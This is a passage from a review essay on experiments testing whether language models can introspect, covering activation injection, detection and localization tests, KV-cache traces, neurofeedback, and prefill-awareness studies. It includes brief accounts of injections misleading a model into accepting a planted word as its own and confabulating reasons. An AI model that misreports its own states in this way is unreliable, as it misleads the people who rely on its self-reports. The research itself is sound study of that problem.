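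In the third experiment, the injection stopped at the end of the question. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but mentioned the concept less often when the injection was at layers 50 to 90. At layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so continued steering cannot explain why Qwen named it correctly there. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an injection can leave traces in the cache that keep influencing the model's words without the model recognizing them. *Latent Introspection* reports that a model can pick out a concept injected earlier in the conversation, and takes such traces as evidence of introspection. The two sides agree that the information persists but disagree about whether the model has recognized it.

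The fourth experiment measured when each guess appeared in Qwen's answer. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct guesses appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. Qwen indicated whether there was an injection earlier, often from the first token. According to Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen defaults to "apple" unless steering has had enough time to push it towards the right word.

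The delay also reveals a gap in Lindsey's scoring rule. The rule requires the model to say yes before it names the concept, so the yes can't be based on a name the model has already written, but the name could still be inferred from earlier text. A model could say yes at once, write 40 words containing hints of bread because of the steering, and then work out the concept by reading its own answer. To exclude this, the experimenter would have to stop the injection before the answer or accept only names given in the first few words.

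Lederman and Mahowald compare their findings with an influential 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which argued that people explaining their own behaviour often infer a plausible reason rather than observe the real one. Their main evidence was that outsiders could guess roughly the same explanations that the people themselves gave. On this comparison, the language model detects that something is unusual but makes up what it was.

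The comparison fits Qwen, because an outsider who knew Qwen's habits but not its activations would expect it to say "apple." The comparison is harder to apply to detection, since an outsider with the same prompt cannot tell an injected trial from a control trial. A test closer to Nisbett and Wilson's control would give an unaltered copy of the model the prompt and the first few dozen words of the injected model's response, then ask it to name the concept. If the copy did as well as the injected model, the injected model's correct answers would not be evidence of privileged access.

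### Shiller's tests on many models

In December 2026, Shiller reran existing experiments on many models and examined how accurate answers relate to a model's habit of denying mental states because it identifies as an AI. This habit works against yes-bias, so two models with the same sensitivity can score very differently. He attributes much of the apparent introspection in open models to other factors, but he does not rule out introspection and thinks a definite answer is not yet possible.

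His sceptical conclusion depends on his openly stated assumption that nobody should take it for granted that current training methods are likely to produce introspection. This assumption matters because the experiments leave room for both readings. Suppose the results are three times as likely if a model introspects as if it does not. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance of introspection should now put it at 25%, while someone who started at 50% should put it at 75%.

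*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives several reasons to start with a low estimate of the chance that models can introspect. In their first and longest stage of training, models learn to predict text that others wrote, and access to their own activations would not obviously help much with that. Later training rewards answers that people like or that a program can verify, and it is hard to see why producing either kind would require introspection. Even a model that could introspect might not report what it found, because "I" refers to somebody else in most of the text it learned from.

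According to the essay, a mechanism for noticing unusual combinations of concepts could be useful, since they may deserve closer attention. But the model would not need to treat such a signal as information about itself, and could just as well attribute the oddity to the text or its author. That would fit Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model with an injected concept readily reports that another model has an injected thought.

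## Telling altered internal states from unusual input

A model may detect an unusual internal state without identifying its cause. An injection can put the model's activations in an unusual state, but so can a strange prompt. If the model reports tampering in both cases, it has detected something unusual but hasn't distinguished tampering from unusual input.

### An injected word and a written sentence

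Lindsey derived his concept vectors from activations that text had produced, so the model might treat an injected vector as a word in its input. To check this, he showed the model a sentence and injected the vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", at the sentence's tokens. In one version of the prompt, he asked the model which word it thought about while reading and told it to answer immediately. In the other, he asked it to repeat the sentence.

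Lindsey did this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. He graded the word against a list of ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time, and counted the sentence as correct only if the model reproduced it exactly. Opus 4.1 could do both at medium strengths and in a certain range of layers, and its best layer was the same as in the main test. All the models he tested got both right well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

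The injection therefore did not overwrite the text, and the model could report either the word or the sentence depending on the question. But neither question was about where the word came from, and a model merely inclined to say "bread" would also say it when asked for a word. The experiment shows that the word and the sentence remain separately available, but it does not show that the model knows which one came from outside the text.

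Lindsey did not find the result particularly surprising, because earlier research had found that middle and late layers represent more abstract content than the tokens themselves. The Opus models did much worse when he left out the prompt's instruction to answer immediately, so he treats the experiment as proof that models can do this, not that they generally do.

### Pushing the model towards a concept with text alone

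In Lindsey's main test, the statements "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues point out that no success rate on such a test can show which of the two the model is reporting. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which the activations are unaltered but the prompt begins with about twenty sentences such as "You are obsessed with rivers" and "The key to happiness is rivers". The prompt then gives the usual explanation of the experiment, followed by the question.

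The tests covered five open models and 32 concepts. When the model had two response options, it could say only whether the researcher had injected a thought. A third option, added in some tests, let it say that the researcher had manipulated the prompt.

| Model | Reports an injection on control trials | On injected trials | On gaslight trials | Result with three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Very rarely | Clearly more often | Often | Near chance, with too many answers of "injection" |
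| Qwen3 32B | Very rarely | Clearly more often | Often | Strong preference for "control" |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% | Does not separate injections from gaslight trials |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% | Close to guessing on both |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% | Nearly always "control" |

Gemma never reported an injection on control trials, which is a good sign by Lindsey's standard. But it reported injections more than four times as often after a manipulated prompt as after a real injection.

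With only two options, however, a model could reasonably answer "injected thought" on a gaslight trial. Someone has tried to plant a thought in the model, although through text, so that answer is arguably a better description than "nothing". The three-option test is fairer because it includes the right answer.

For Llama 70B, Singh and colleagues also tried a more conversational version of the three-option prompt. It gave these results:

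| What the researchers did | Model answers "control" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

With equal numbers of each kind of trial, the model would be right 44.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the researchers injected a vector, the model named the two kinds of intervention about equally often, so it could hardly tell which had occurred. This supports Singh and colleagues' main conclusion.

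The model reported some kind of intervention more often after injections than after odd text: on 78% of injected trials, compared with 45% of gaslight trials and 34% of control trials. A general sensitivity to anything unusual could still produce this pattern if the injections disturbed the model more than the odd text did. The researchers did not match the two disturbances for size.

On gaslight trials, the manipulation is visible in the prompt, so a model could identify it without access to its own activations. Yet on most of these trials, Llama answered that nothing had happened. It may have misunderstood what counts as manipulating a prompt, or had trouble choosing between three numbered options. If so, its confusion about injections could also be partly a failure to understand the task.

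When Lederman and Mahowald used written hints, an odd word in the reply never caused a false alarm, which is some evidence against general sensitivity to odd text. This does not contradict the result with twenty sentences about an obsession, because a single odd word is a much weaker manipulation and Lederman and Mahowald tested larger models. Together, the two results suggest that the amount and kind of odd text matter.

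### Differences from Lindsey's test

Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, which are closed to outside researchers, so their results show only that open models can pass a test like Lindsey's without distinguishing injections from text. It is unknown whether Claude would also fail with three options.

They also changed the procedure in several ways. Their models had to begin with a number that stood for an answer, and the researchers scored that choice without requiring the model to identify the right concept. They suggest that if Llama 70B's two-option score were evidence of introspection, Llama would be much better at introspection than Claude. That comparison overrates Llama, since Lindsey also required the right concept.

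For every model except Gemma, the researchers injected only at the tokens of the final question, because continuing the injection into the answer made the answer unintelligible. This limit probably matters little for detection, since the first token of the answer already shows the model's choice.

The injection layer may matter more. Singh and colleagues searched over layers and strengths and reported the setting at which each model did best. For Llama 70B, the best layer was layer 2 of 80, far earlier than Lindsey's. An injection so close to the input may be especially hard to distinguish from input text. A model could be worse at detecting later injections but better at recognizing them as injections. Researchers would have to report the three-option results for each layer to find out.

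The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern with only one of the two versions of the two-option prompt. In every case where a model reproduced the pattern, it failed to separate the interventions reliably when given three options.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which they take to mean that a report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. Information theory offers a way to write this. Let X be all the text the model has processed, S its activations and R its report. The condition is then

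I(R; S | X) > 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knew the text would learn about the report from the activations.

No model could meet a literal version of this condition in ordinary use. The network computes its activations from the text, so the same text produces the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. An observer with the text and a copy of the model could calculate S, so being told S would give the observer no new information. The condition is useful only if it limits how much computation the observer may use, which is why Song and colleagues compare a model with third parties that use no more computation than the model does.

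An injection avoids this problem because the experimenter adds something that does not come from the text. Let Z be 1 on injected trials and 0 on control trials. If half the trials are injected and the prompts are identical, someone who sees only the prompt has one full bit of uncertainty about Z. With a hit rate of 20% and no false alarms, the model says yes on 10% of all trials, and its answer provides

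I(R; Z | X) = h(0.1) − ½h(0.2) ≈ 0.469 − 0.361 ≈ 0.11 bits,

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer that is yes with probability p. The answer removes about a ninth of the uncertainty. This is not much, but it is more than the prompt provides, and Singh and colleagues accept that injection tests meet the first condition by design.

Their second condition is second-order computation. The model must produce its report from a representation of one of its own representations, such as "my normal representation was manipulated". Singh and colleagues use sentiment analysis to explain why the first condition is not enough. When a model judges whether a film review is positive, it computes its answer from its activations, but nobody takes this as evidence that it introspects on its representation of sentiment. All of a model's computations use its activations,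 so a report that depends on them may be no different in kind from a sentiment judgment.

They compare this with reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A language model always uses its internal states, and the question is whether it also obtains descriptions of them and acts on those.

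Accurate reports of tampering cannot settle whether a model represents its activations as activations. Suppose an injection makes the activation vector longer, and a simple rule produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever the length exceeds a threshold. The reports could be very reliable even though nothing in the system represents activations in this way. Singh and colleagues therefore say that even a model that passed their three-option test would not have met the second condition.

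### Neurofeedback and labels that the text gives away

Tests without an injection may not meet even the first condition. In human neurofeedback, a person sees a live measurement of their own brain activity, such as a circle that grows and shrinks, and tries to change that activity. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted this to Llama and Qwen models. The researchers showed a model many sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1, and asked it to label a new one.

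The labels came from the model's own activations. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, measured how far the average extended along a chosen direction, and split the results into two groups. They found one direction by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell moral from immoral sentences. They also used principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence.

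The model labelled new sentences more accurately as it saw more examples. It did best with the direction for morality. Among principal components, it did better with those that accounted for more of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity, but did not claim that this goes beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two controls. Labels from the morality direction largely match the morality of the sentences, so a model can predict them by judging what the sentences describe. To address this, the first control shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The new direction still labeled each sentence based on the model's activations, but the labels no longer had anything to do with morality. The model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would have reached by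 always choosing the more common label.

For the first principal component, a classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did from examples. The classifier was trained only on the average of the sentence's word embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer processes them, so it had no information about how the words related to each other. Experiments with Llama 8B and 70B gave similar results.

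The classifier's success shows that the words were enough to predict the labels, so the model's success is not evidence of privileged access. The classifier's result does not show that the model used the words in the same way. The model struggles with the shuffled labels, where the meaning of a sentence gives no help. It may have no access to its activations, or the new direction may just be hard to read. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that directions accounting for less variation were harder. Singh and colleagues do not claim that every version of the test must fail.

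Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs. In that study, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements that contradicted what they had learned in training. They measured how strongly the activations represented each of the two answers, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples. On a balanced set, where guessing would give 33%, Llama 3 70B was right 47% of the time for the true answer and 39% for the false one. Singh and colleagues' classifiers did better, with 49% to 50% and 51% to 54% respectively, though they saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

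Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected an activation representing the false answer while keeping the text the same, and the model's predictions shifted accordingly. The text alone cannot explain this shift. But Singh and colleagues reply that the model could be predicting the group from its representations of the two names, which the injection had changed. If so, the shift shows that the altered representations influence the predictions, but not that the model monitors those representations.

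Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations. Here too, a model can succeed through the text it writes, for example by writing a moral sentence to raise its score for morality. When the researchers supplied the sentence themselves, the effect was much smaller. *In-Context Neurofeedback* removed the examples, had the model repeat one sentence for 50 turns and showed it only a score. With sentences about sentiment, measured positivity rose whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random, so most of the change was unrelated to the feedback. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) later tested ten models with fixed sentences and found no control in seven and effects of at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale in the other three (*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*).

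### Is noticing an anomaly already self-monitoring?

Singh and colleagues treat a general sensitivity to irregularity as an alternative to introspection, but one could object that it is a form of introspection. On an injected trial the text is ordinary, and only the model's processing is unusual. If the model reports "something is unusual", that report is true of its internal state, and a reader could not have learned this from the prompt. The model may be wrong about the cause, but a person who feels dizzy has also noticed something about themselves, even if they cannot tell whether the cause is illness or a moving floor.

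Lindsey's fourth condition is compatible with this view, because the model may register nothing about its own state except that a thought was unusual in its context.

Singh and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish second-order representation from knowing where a signal came from. A system could monitor the content of its states without knowing what caused them, and a system without any self-monitoring could learn to recognize the typical effects of an injection. Neither passing nor failing the three-option test would therefore settle whether a model introspects. The test addresses the narrower claim that the model's reports track alterations of its activations in particular.

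They reply that the objection makes introspection too easy. A model that spots a spelling mistake also computes something from its activations, some of which are presumably unusual. If detecting an anomaly in activations were enough for introspection, proofreading would count as introspection. They draw on the philosopher William Ramsey, who argued that calling something a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable cause. For example, the metal strip in a thermometer bends with the temperature, but saying that the strip represents temperature adds little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

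This is a good reason not to count every anomaly detector as self-monitoring, but it does not exclude all of them. It depends on what the detector responds to and how the rest of the network uses its signal. There is little reason to say the signal is about the model itself if it appears for spelling mistakes, strange prompts and injections alike, and leads to the same answer each time. But a signal that appears mainly when the activations do not fit the text, and makes the model check its work or express less confidence, does much of what people mean by self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues likewise count suitable generalization and use in calibration, hedging or control as stronger evidence, though not as proof.

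At many layers, Lederman and Mahowald's models reported injections in another model about as readily as in themselves. The signal behind such reports may carry information about the model's own state, but the network does not reliably use it as information about that state.

### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

The three-option test compares an unusual prompt with an injection, but both make the model's state more unusual. A better experiment would include an alteration that makes the state less unusual. Singh and colleagues suggest this general approach for a detector that responds to the length of the activation vector. They would test it on long vectors without an intervention and on interventions that do not produce long vectors.

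An experimenter could apply the same idea to concepts. They could insert the unrelated word "bread" into a passage about railways, which should make the activations unusual for such a passage. On some trials, they would also subtract enough of the "bread" vector to bring the activations back towards those for the original passage. The text would then be odd and the activations altered, but the internal state would be closer to normal.

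| Text | Alteration | Prediction if the model reports unusual states | Prediction if it reports alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | No | No |
| Ordinary | Add "bread" | Yes | Yes |
| "Bread" out of place | None | Yes | No |
| "Bread" out of place | Subtract "bread" | Fewer yes answers than without the subtraction | More yes answers than without the subtraction |

Lindsey's design uses only the first two rows, where the predictions are the same, and not the last row, where they are opposite. The experimenter would need to measure how unusual the activations are without relying on the model's answers, for example by calculating their distance from the activations for many ordinary passages. The subtraction could also leave the activations unusual in some other way, so it would be important to measure them at later layers too.

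If the model reported the subtraction, it could still be recognizing a typical effect of subtracting vectors without representing its own state. Researchers would have to find the internal signal behind the report, as Macar and colleagues have begun to do for ordinary injections, and disable that signal. If the model then stopped reporting alterations and became worse at judging its own confidence, but could still find the misplaced word in the passage, the signal would be hard to explain as a general detector of odd text.

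## Detecting alterations made earlier in a conversation

In most of the tests so far, the injection is still running when the model reads the question, so the injection can influence the answer directly. An experimenter can prevent this by stopping the injection before asking. The model then processes the question normally, and the only trace of the injection is in the cache, where the model stored its results for the earlier tokens.

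The KV cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. For each later token, attention compares that token's query vector with all the stored keys and gives the most weight to the values whose keys match best. An injection changes the keys and values of the tokens it covers in every layer after the injection point, and they stay changed after the injection stops. If software deleted the cache and recomputed it from the text, these changes would disappear, because the text contains no sign of the injection.

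### Injecting only in the first turn

*Latent Introspection* applies this design to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. The researchers made vectors for nine concepts by comparing requests to talk about the concept with requests to talk about anything. They added a vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model read a message explaining the experiment and a meaningless reply they had written for it, a pair of curly brackets. They then removed the vector and asked the model in a second message whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. They began its answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next token would be "yes". They did the same for an identical conversation without an injection.

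The model writes nothing between the injection and the answer, so it can't infer the injection from its own words or reason about it in writing.

Injection made the model more likely to answer "yes", but the effect was too small to notice by reading its answers. In one example from vgel's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, the first version of this work, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%, but the model still denied any injected thought. Averaged over the nine concepts, injection raised the probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. At 0.3%, an experimenter would need over 300 trials on average to see a single "yes".

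The researchers then added text to the first message saying that the model was wrong to think it could not introspect, explaining how the cache carries information forward, and including the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this text, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%. The probability of a false alarm, meaning a "yes" without an injection, rose by 0.6 percentage points to 0.8%.

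The informative text also made the message longer, so the injection covered more tokens, which could have strengthened its effect whatever the text said. vgel and colleagues checked this with meaningless filler of the same length. With the filler, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and only 4.8% with one. The informative text started from the same 0.8% but produced a larger rise, so its content must have mattered. The earlier results for "cat" alone are less clear. For that vector, the filler took the probability from 0.02% to 4.2%, a rise of 5.4 in the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits, compared with 5.0 for the informative text. Length can therefore account for the injection's stronger effect in that case, and the informative text mostly raised the starting probability.

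A general push towards "yes" explains little of the effect. With this way of asking, injections changed the answers to questions with an obvious yes or no by less than 0.2 points. Logits are a better comparison because, as Godet showed, such questions can hide a bias. With the informative text in place, injecting "cat" raised the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits by about 1.6 on the unrelated questions and by 5.0 on the detection question. Random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. The evidence is weaker for questions that tend to confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Answers to these moved by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts they moved more than the answer to the detection question did.

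### Reading the answer before the last layer

To see where the signal arises, the researchers used the logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last. It rescales the residual stream vector h from layer ℓ and multiplies it by U, the matrix that normally produces the logits from the last layer and has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits at layer ℓ = U · norm(hℓ)

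The lens can mislead because training fits U to the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information in other directions. An answer may also appear under a different spelling or in another language, so vgel added up the probabilities of five tokens, including the Chinese word for "yes".

Although the injection ended at layer 42, "yes" became likely only from about layer 48. With the informative text and an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two layers. The sampled answers therefore understate how strongly the earlier layers favored "yes". Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in two much larger models. *Latent Introspection* does not identify the cause, but one possible cause is training that taught the model to deny such abilities.

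However, the late peak is only partly a detection signal. vgel found two rises in the probability of "yes". The first, at layers 46 to 52, appeared only after strong injections with the long prompt. The second, which lasted until about layer 62, also appeared more weakly without any injection. A high probability of "yes" in the late layers can therefore partly reflect the question itself, so only the difference from the control conversation is evidence of detection.

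### Measuring identification in bits

Qwen could not name the injected concept unaided. The researchers therefore gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts and a "no injection" option, shuffled the list for every trial, and used the lens to read which number it favoured. They summarized the results as the mutual information between the injected concept C and the model's choice G:

I(C; G) = H(G) − H(G | C)

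H(G) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the model's choice when the concept is unknown, and H(G | C) is the uncertainty that remains when the concept is known. With nine equally common concepts, the maximum mutual information is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. A model that always chose "programming" would be right on a ninth of the trials but score zero, because its choice would not depend on the concept. Mutual information measures how well the choice predicts the concept, whether or not the choice is correct. A model that always chose "bread" for cats and "cats" for bread would score as high as if it had identified both correctly, so mutual information should be read alongside the share of correct choices.

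The informative text raised the mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Learning 0.61 bits is like narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to about six, and 1.05 bits to between four and five. The table shows the results behind the 1.05-bit figure, omitting the "no injection" option.

| Concept | Probability of choosing it when it is the injected concept | Average probability of choosing it over all nine injections | Ratio |
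|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 6.6 |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.4 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 |
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 1.9 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 |

The first column averages about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. Much of this comes from "programming" and "truth", which the model also chose for many other injections. It hardly ever chose "cats", even though the "cat" vector made it say "yes" more than half the time in vgel's test. Like the larger models, it can detect an injection without identifying it. The researchers also picked the nine concepts partly for how well the model detected them, so they are not a random sample.

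### Vague and incorrect descriptions

The researchers tested 24 prompts, combining each of four descriptions of the alteration with either no extra text or one of five extra texts. One description was correct. In another, the researchers falsely claimed that they had fine-tuned the model's weights. In a third, they said only that they could make a concept "more salient", and the fourth was a poetic description involving echoes. The extra texts included a cheerful one about balcony gardening and one about the history of introspection in human psychology.

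The vague description worked better than the correct one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of correct denials, was 68% to 84% depending on the extra text, compared with 42% to 70% for the correct description. The 42% came from adding a poetic text about salience, which led the model to say "yes" more often without an injection (46.9%) than with one (30.2%). The poetic description combined with the text on human introspection gave the highest mutual information, 1.66 bits. Loose or false statements did not always help, however. When vgel told the model that the injection covered only the space between the brackets, the probability of "yes" for "cat" fell from 53% to 22%.

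The vague description probably works well because it makes the question easier. The model only has to say whether some concept seems particularly salient, and steering makes a concept salient. It can correctly answer "yes" without recognizing that anyone has intervened. The researchers acknowledge this, and also suggest that mentioning manipulation of a model's internals may trigger a trained denial that the vaguer wording avoids. The success of the vague prompts is therefore good evidence that the trace persists in the cache, but weak evidence that the model detects tampering.

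Prompts also do not transfer between models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the correct description alone gave 75.2% balanced accuracy, and adding the text on machine introspection reduced this to 37.9%, because the model then said "yes" on 97% of control trials. Qwen2.5 72B scored 55%, close to chance, without extra text, but 79% to 94% with any of the texts, even the one about gardening. Singh and colleagues had found no detection in that model, which may be due more to their prompt than to the model.

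### Whether a stored trace amounts to noticing

Lederman and Mahowald's objection that an injection can leave traces the model never recognizes also applies to choices from the list. Shuffling the list rules out the simplest alternative to recognition, since a tendency to say "love" does not help the model choose the right digit. But a lingering representation of love could still make "love" stand out in the list, and the model could then choose its number. An experimenter could test this by asking the model to pick any item it liked from the same list. If the mutual information stayed the same, the choice would not depend on being asked about an injection.

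*Latent Introspection* accepts the objection and claims only "concept-specific intervention reporting", in which later processing uses the persisting representation to answer. The paper does not claim that the model represents its earlier state as its own.

A stored trace can influence a model's choices without any self-monitoring. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models describe two meaningless "zones". They then rebuilt the cache from the same text while adding a vector for good or bad feelings at the passages about one zone, and switched the vector off before asking the model which zone it would continue in. In five of seven open models, the choice shifted in the direction of the hidden vector. In the three models tested further, the effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit. The models seem to have used the trace as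 information about the zone, without treating it as a record of their own state.

*Latent Introspection* also tests a different kind of earlier alteration. A copy of Qwen that other researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code processed the first turn, and the ordinary model then received its cache. The probability of "yes" rose by 0.8 percentage points on the detection questions but by 11.9 on questions with no clear answer, such as whether a calzone is a pizza. vgel had first interpreted similar results as a sign of introspection, but the later paper does not count them as detection.

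### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey also used an injection earlier in the conversation to study how the model judges whether it meant to say something. As in his test with written sentences, he showed Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but this time he prefilled the reply with a random word such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

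It could have reached this verdict in two ways. It could reread the sentence and work out afresh whether "bread" was a likely reply. Or it could consult what it had computed before the reply, including its prediction of what it was about to say. For an assistant, such a prediction works like an intention, because the software draws its next word from it. Lindsey tested the second possibility by changing the earlier activations without changing the text. He compared three conditions over 50 pairs of sentences and words:

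- no injection
- an injection of the prefilled word's concept at the tokens of the sentence
- an injection of some other word's concept at the same tokens

With the matching concept injected, Opus 4.1 less often called the word an accident and more often said it was intended. The third condition shows that the match mattered, and that the injection didn't just confuse the model as any disturbance might. When Lindsey instead injected the matching concept during the question after the prefill, it had no similar effect. The concept had to be present before the word appeared, so a tendency to speak well of bread while answering can't explain the result.

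Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, though many of the other Claude models showed some. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway through the network. There was no effect at the layer about two-thirds of the way through, which had worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey infers that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks.

The result is evidence that the model checks its words against earlier activations, since the text was the same in every condition. It also shows that an injection can mislead this check. The model never chose the word "bread", but after the injection it accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The injection works here only if the model takes the concept for its own, whereas a model succeeds in the main test by treating the injected concept as foreign.

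It is less certain that the model consults an intention. An injection at the sentence's tokens might make the sentence seem partly about bread, so that "bread" becomes a sensible reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model can do that and still associate the sentence with something new. The monkey experiments have a similar problem, because stimulating the cortex may have changed what the monkeys saw. Lindsey allows for possibilities between rereading the text and consulting a fully formed intention.

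Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, followed this up in Llama 3.1 70B by patching the cache instead of adding a vector. They paired open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, with specific ones, such as to describe haggis. The model had to answer and then say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When it had freely chosen a food, replacing the stored keys and values of the open request with those of the haggis request made it wrongly report a prefill. This happened for all eight topics they tried, though not at every point where they made the swap. When they had prefilled text about haggis, the same replacement made the model stop reporting the prefill.

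The swap worked even when they made it after the answer, just before the verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it gives its verdict. This is consistent with Lindsey's control, in which a later injection failed, because the late swap still changed what the model had stored about the earlier tokens. But the replacement came from a request that names haggis, so the model may have compared its answer with what the user seemed to have asked, not with what it had planned to say. Lindsey's injection left the request intact, so it is better evidence about which comparison the model makes.

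Newer models also disown inserted text when researchers have not altered their activations. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, flagged 9% to 35% of prefills that contradicted its preferences and none of its own untampered replies. One of the main cues was an unfamiliar writing style, which a model can notice by rereading the text.

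## Tests that use choices, bets and location instead of a yes or no

When a model is asked whether it detects an injected thought, its answer depends both on whether the injection left information it can use and on whether it will report that information. Training may have taught the model to deny having thoughts, and an injection may make it more likely to say yes. An experimenter can avoid both problems by having the model choose among answers that are equally easy to give, or by setting a task in which it does better if it uses information about its own state. The model then doesn't have to claim an inner life, and the experimenter can compare its score with chance.

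### Which sentence was altered

In *Introspection via localization*, Godet tests whether a model can tell where an injection is, instead of whether there is one. He shows the model five short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and tells it that he will inject a thought into one of them. He also writes the start of its reply, which says that it detects an injected thought and stops just before the sentence number. The model supplies only the number, so neither a habit of denying injections nor a push towards answering yes can affect the score.

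For each trial, Godet draws five sentences from a list of 100 and one of 50 concept vectors, then injects the vector into the sentences one at a time. A model that always answers "3" is right 20% of the time. The same is true if the vector makes the model favour a particular number. Confusion should also bring the score down towards 20%, whereas in a yes-or-no test a confused model can appear to detect the injection.

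Godet tested open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, making 500 predictions with each. Accuracy rose above chance at about 1 billion parameters and improved steadily with size. When he tried every layer of Gemma 3 27B, the highest accuracy was 98%, at layer 18 of 62. Picking the best layer favors lucky results, and each layer had only 50 predictions, but 98% is too far above the 20% expected by chance to be luck.

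Godet suggests that models do so much better here than in Lindsey's test because they are unwilling to report what they detect. Signal detection theory supports a version of this. Suppose each sentence produces some evidence of an injection, the injected one produces d' standard deviations more on average, and the model picks the sentence with the most evidence. It is then right with probability

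P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)⁴ dx,

where φ(x − d′) is the density of the injected sentence's evidence at x, and Φ(x)⁴ is the chance that the other four all fall below x. With d' = 1.75, the rough estimate for Claude Opus 4.1 in Lindsey's test, P is about 72%. A model that reports only a fifth of injections could therefore locate nearly three-quarters of them with the same sensitivity, because picking the largest value requires no threshold. The calculation assumes that injecting into one sentence produces as much evidence as Lindsey's longer injection, so it does not predict how Claude would score.

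In a comment on *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Godet argues that success in his test must imply genuine access to internal states. Other commenters found a simpler description of what the models do. One pointed out that Godet's vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", and found that models picked the injected sentence at least as accurately when asked which sentence was most abstract as when asked where the injection was. They picked it at chance level when asked which sentence they preferred, so the injection does not make them name that sentence regardless of the question.

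Another commenter changed the text of one sentence instead of its activations. Qwen2.5 14B named the injected sentence on 90.2% of ordinary trials, but it also named a sentence with typos on 100% of trials and a French one on 87.2%. When one sentence had an injection and another had typos, it named the one with typos 93.8% of the time, and a warning about decoys hardly helped. When the other sentence was in French, it named the injected sentence 60.1% of the time and the French one 36.6%. The models seem to pick whichever sentence stands out most. On ordinary trials, picking the injected sentence still requires information that is not in the text, but the model does not have to recognize the injection as such.

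Zou and colleagues scored a stricter version with ten positions and a "none" option. Across six ways of labelling the positions, their three models named the right position on 44% to 66% of injected trials and correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of clean ones. When the researchers put the concept word at a position and injected nothing, the models rarely named that position. However, an extra word in a list of words stands out less than a sentence full of typos. The "none" option also means that results again depend on how willing a model is to name a position. With digits in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B answered "none" on only 13.3% of clean trials.

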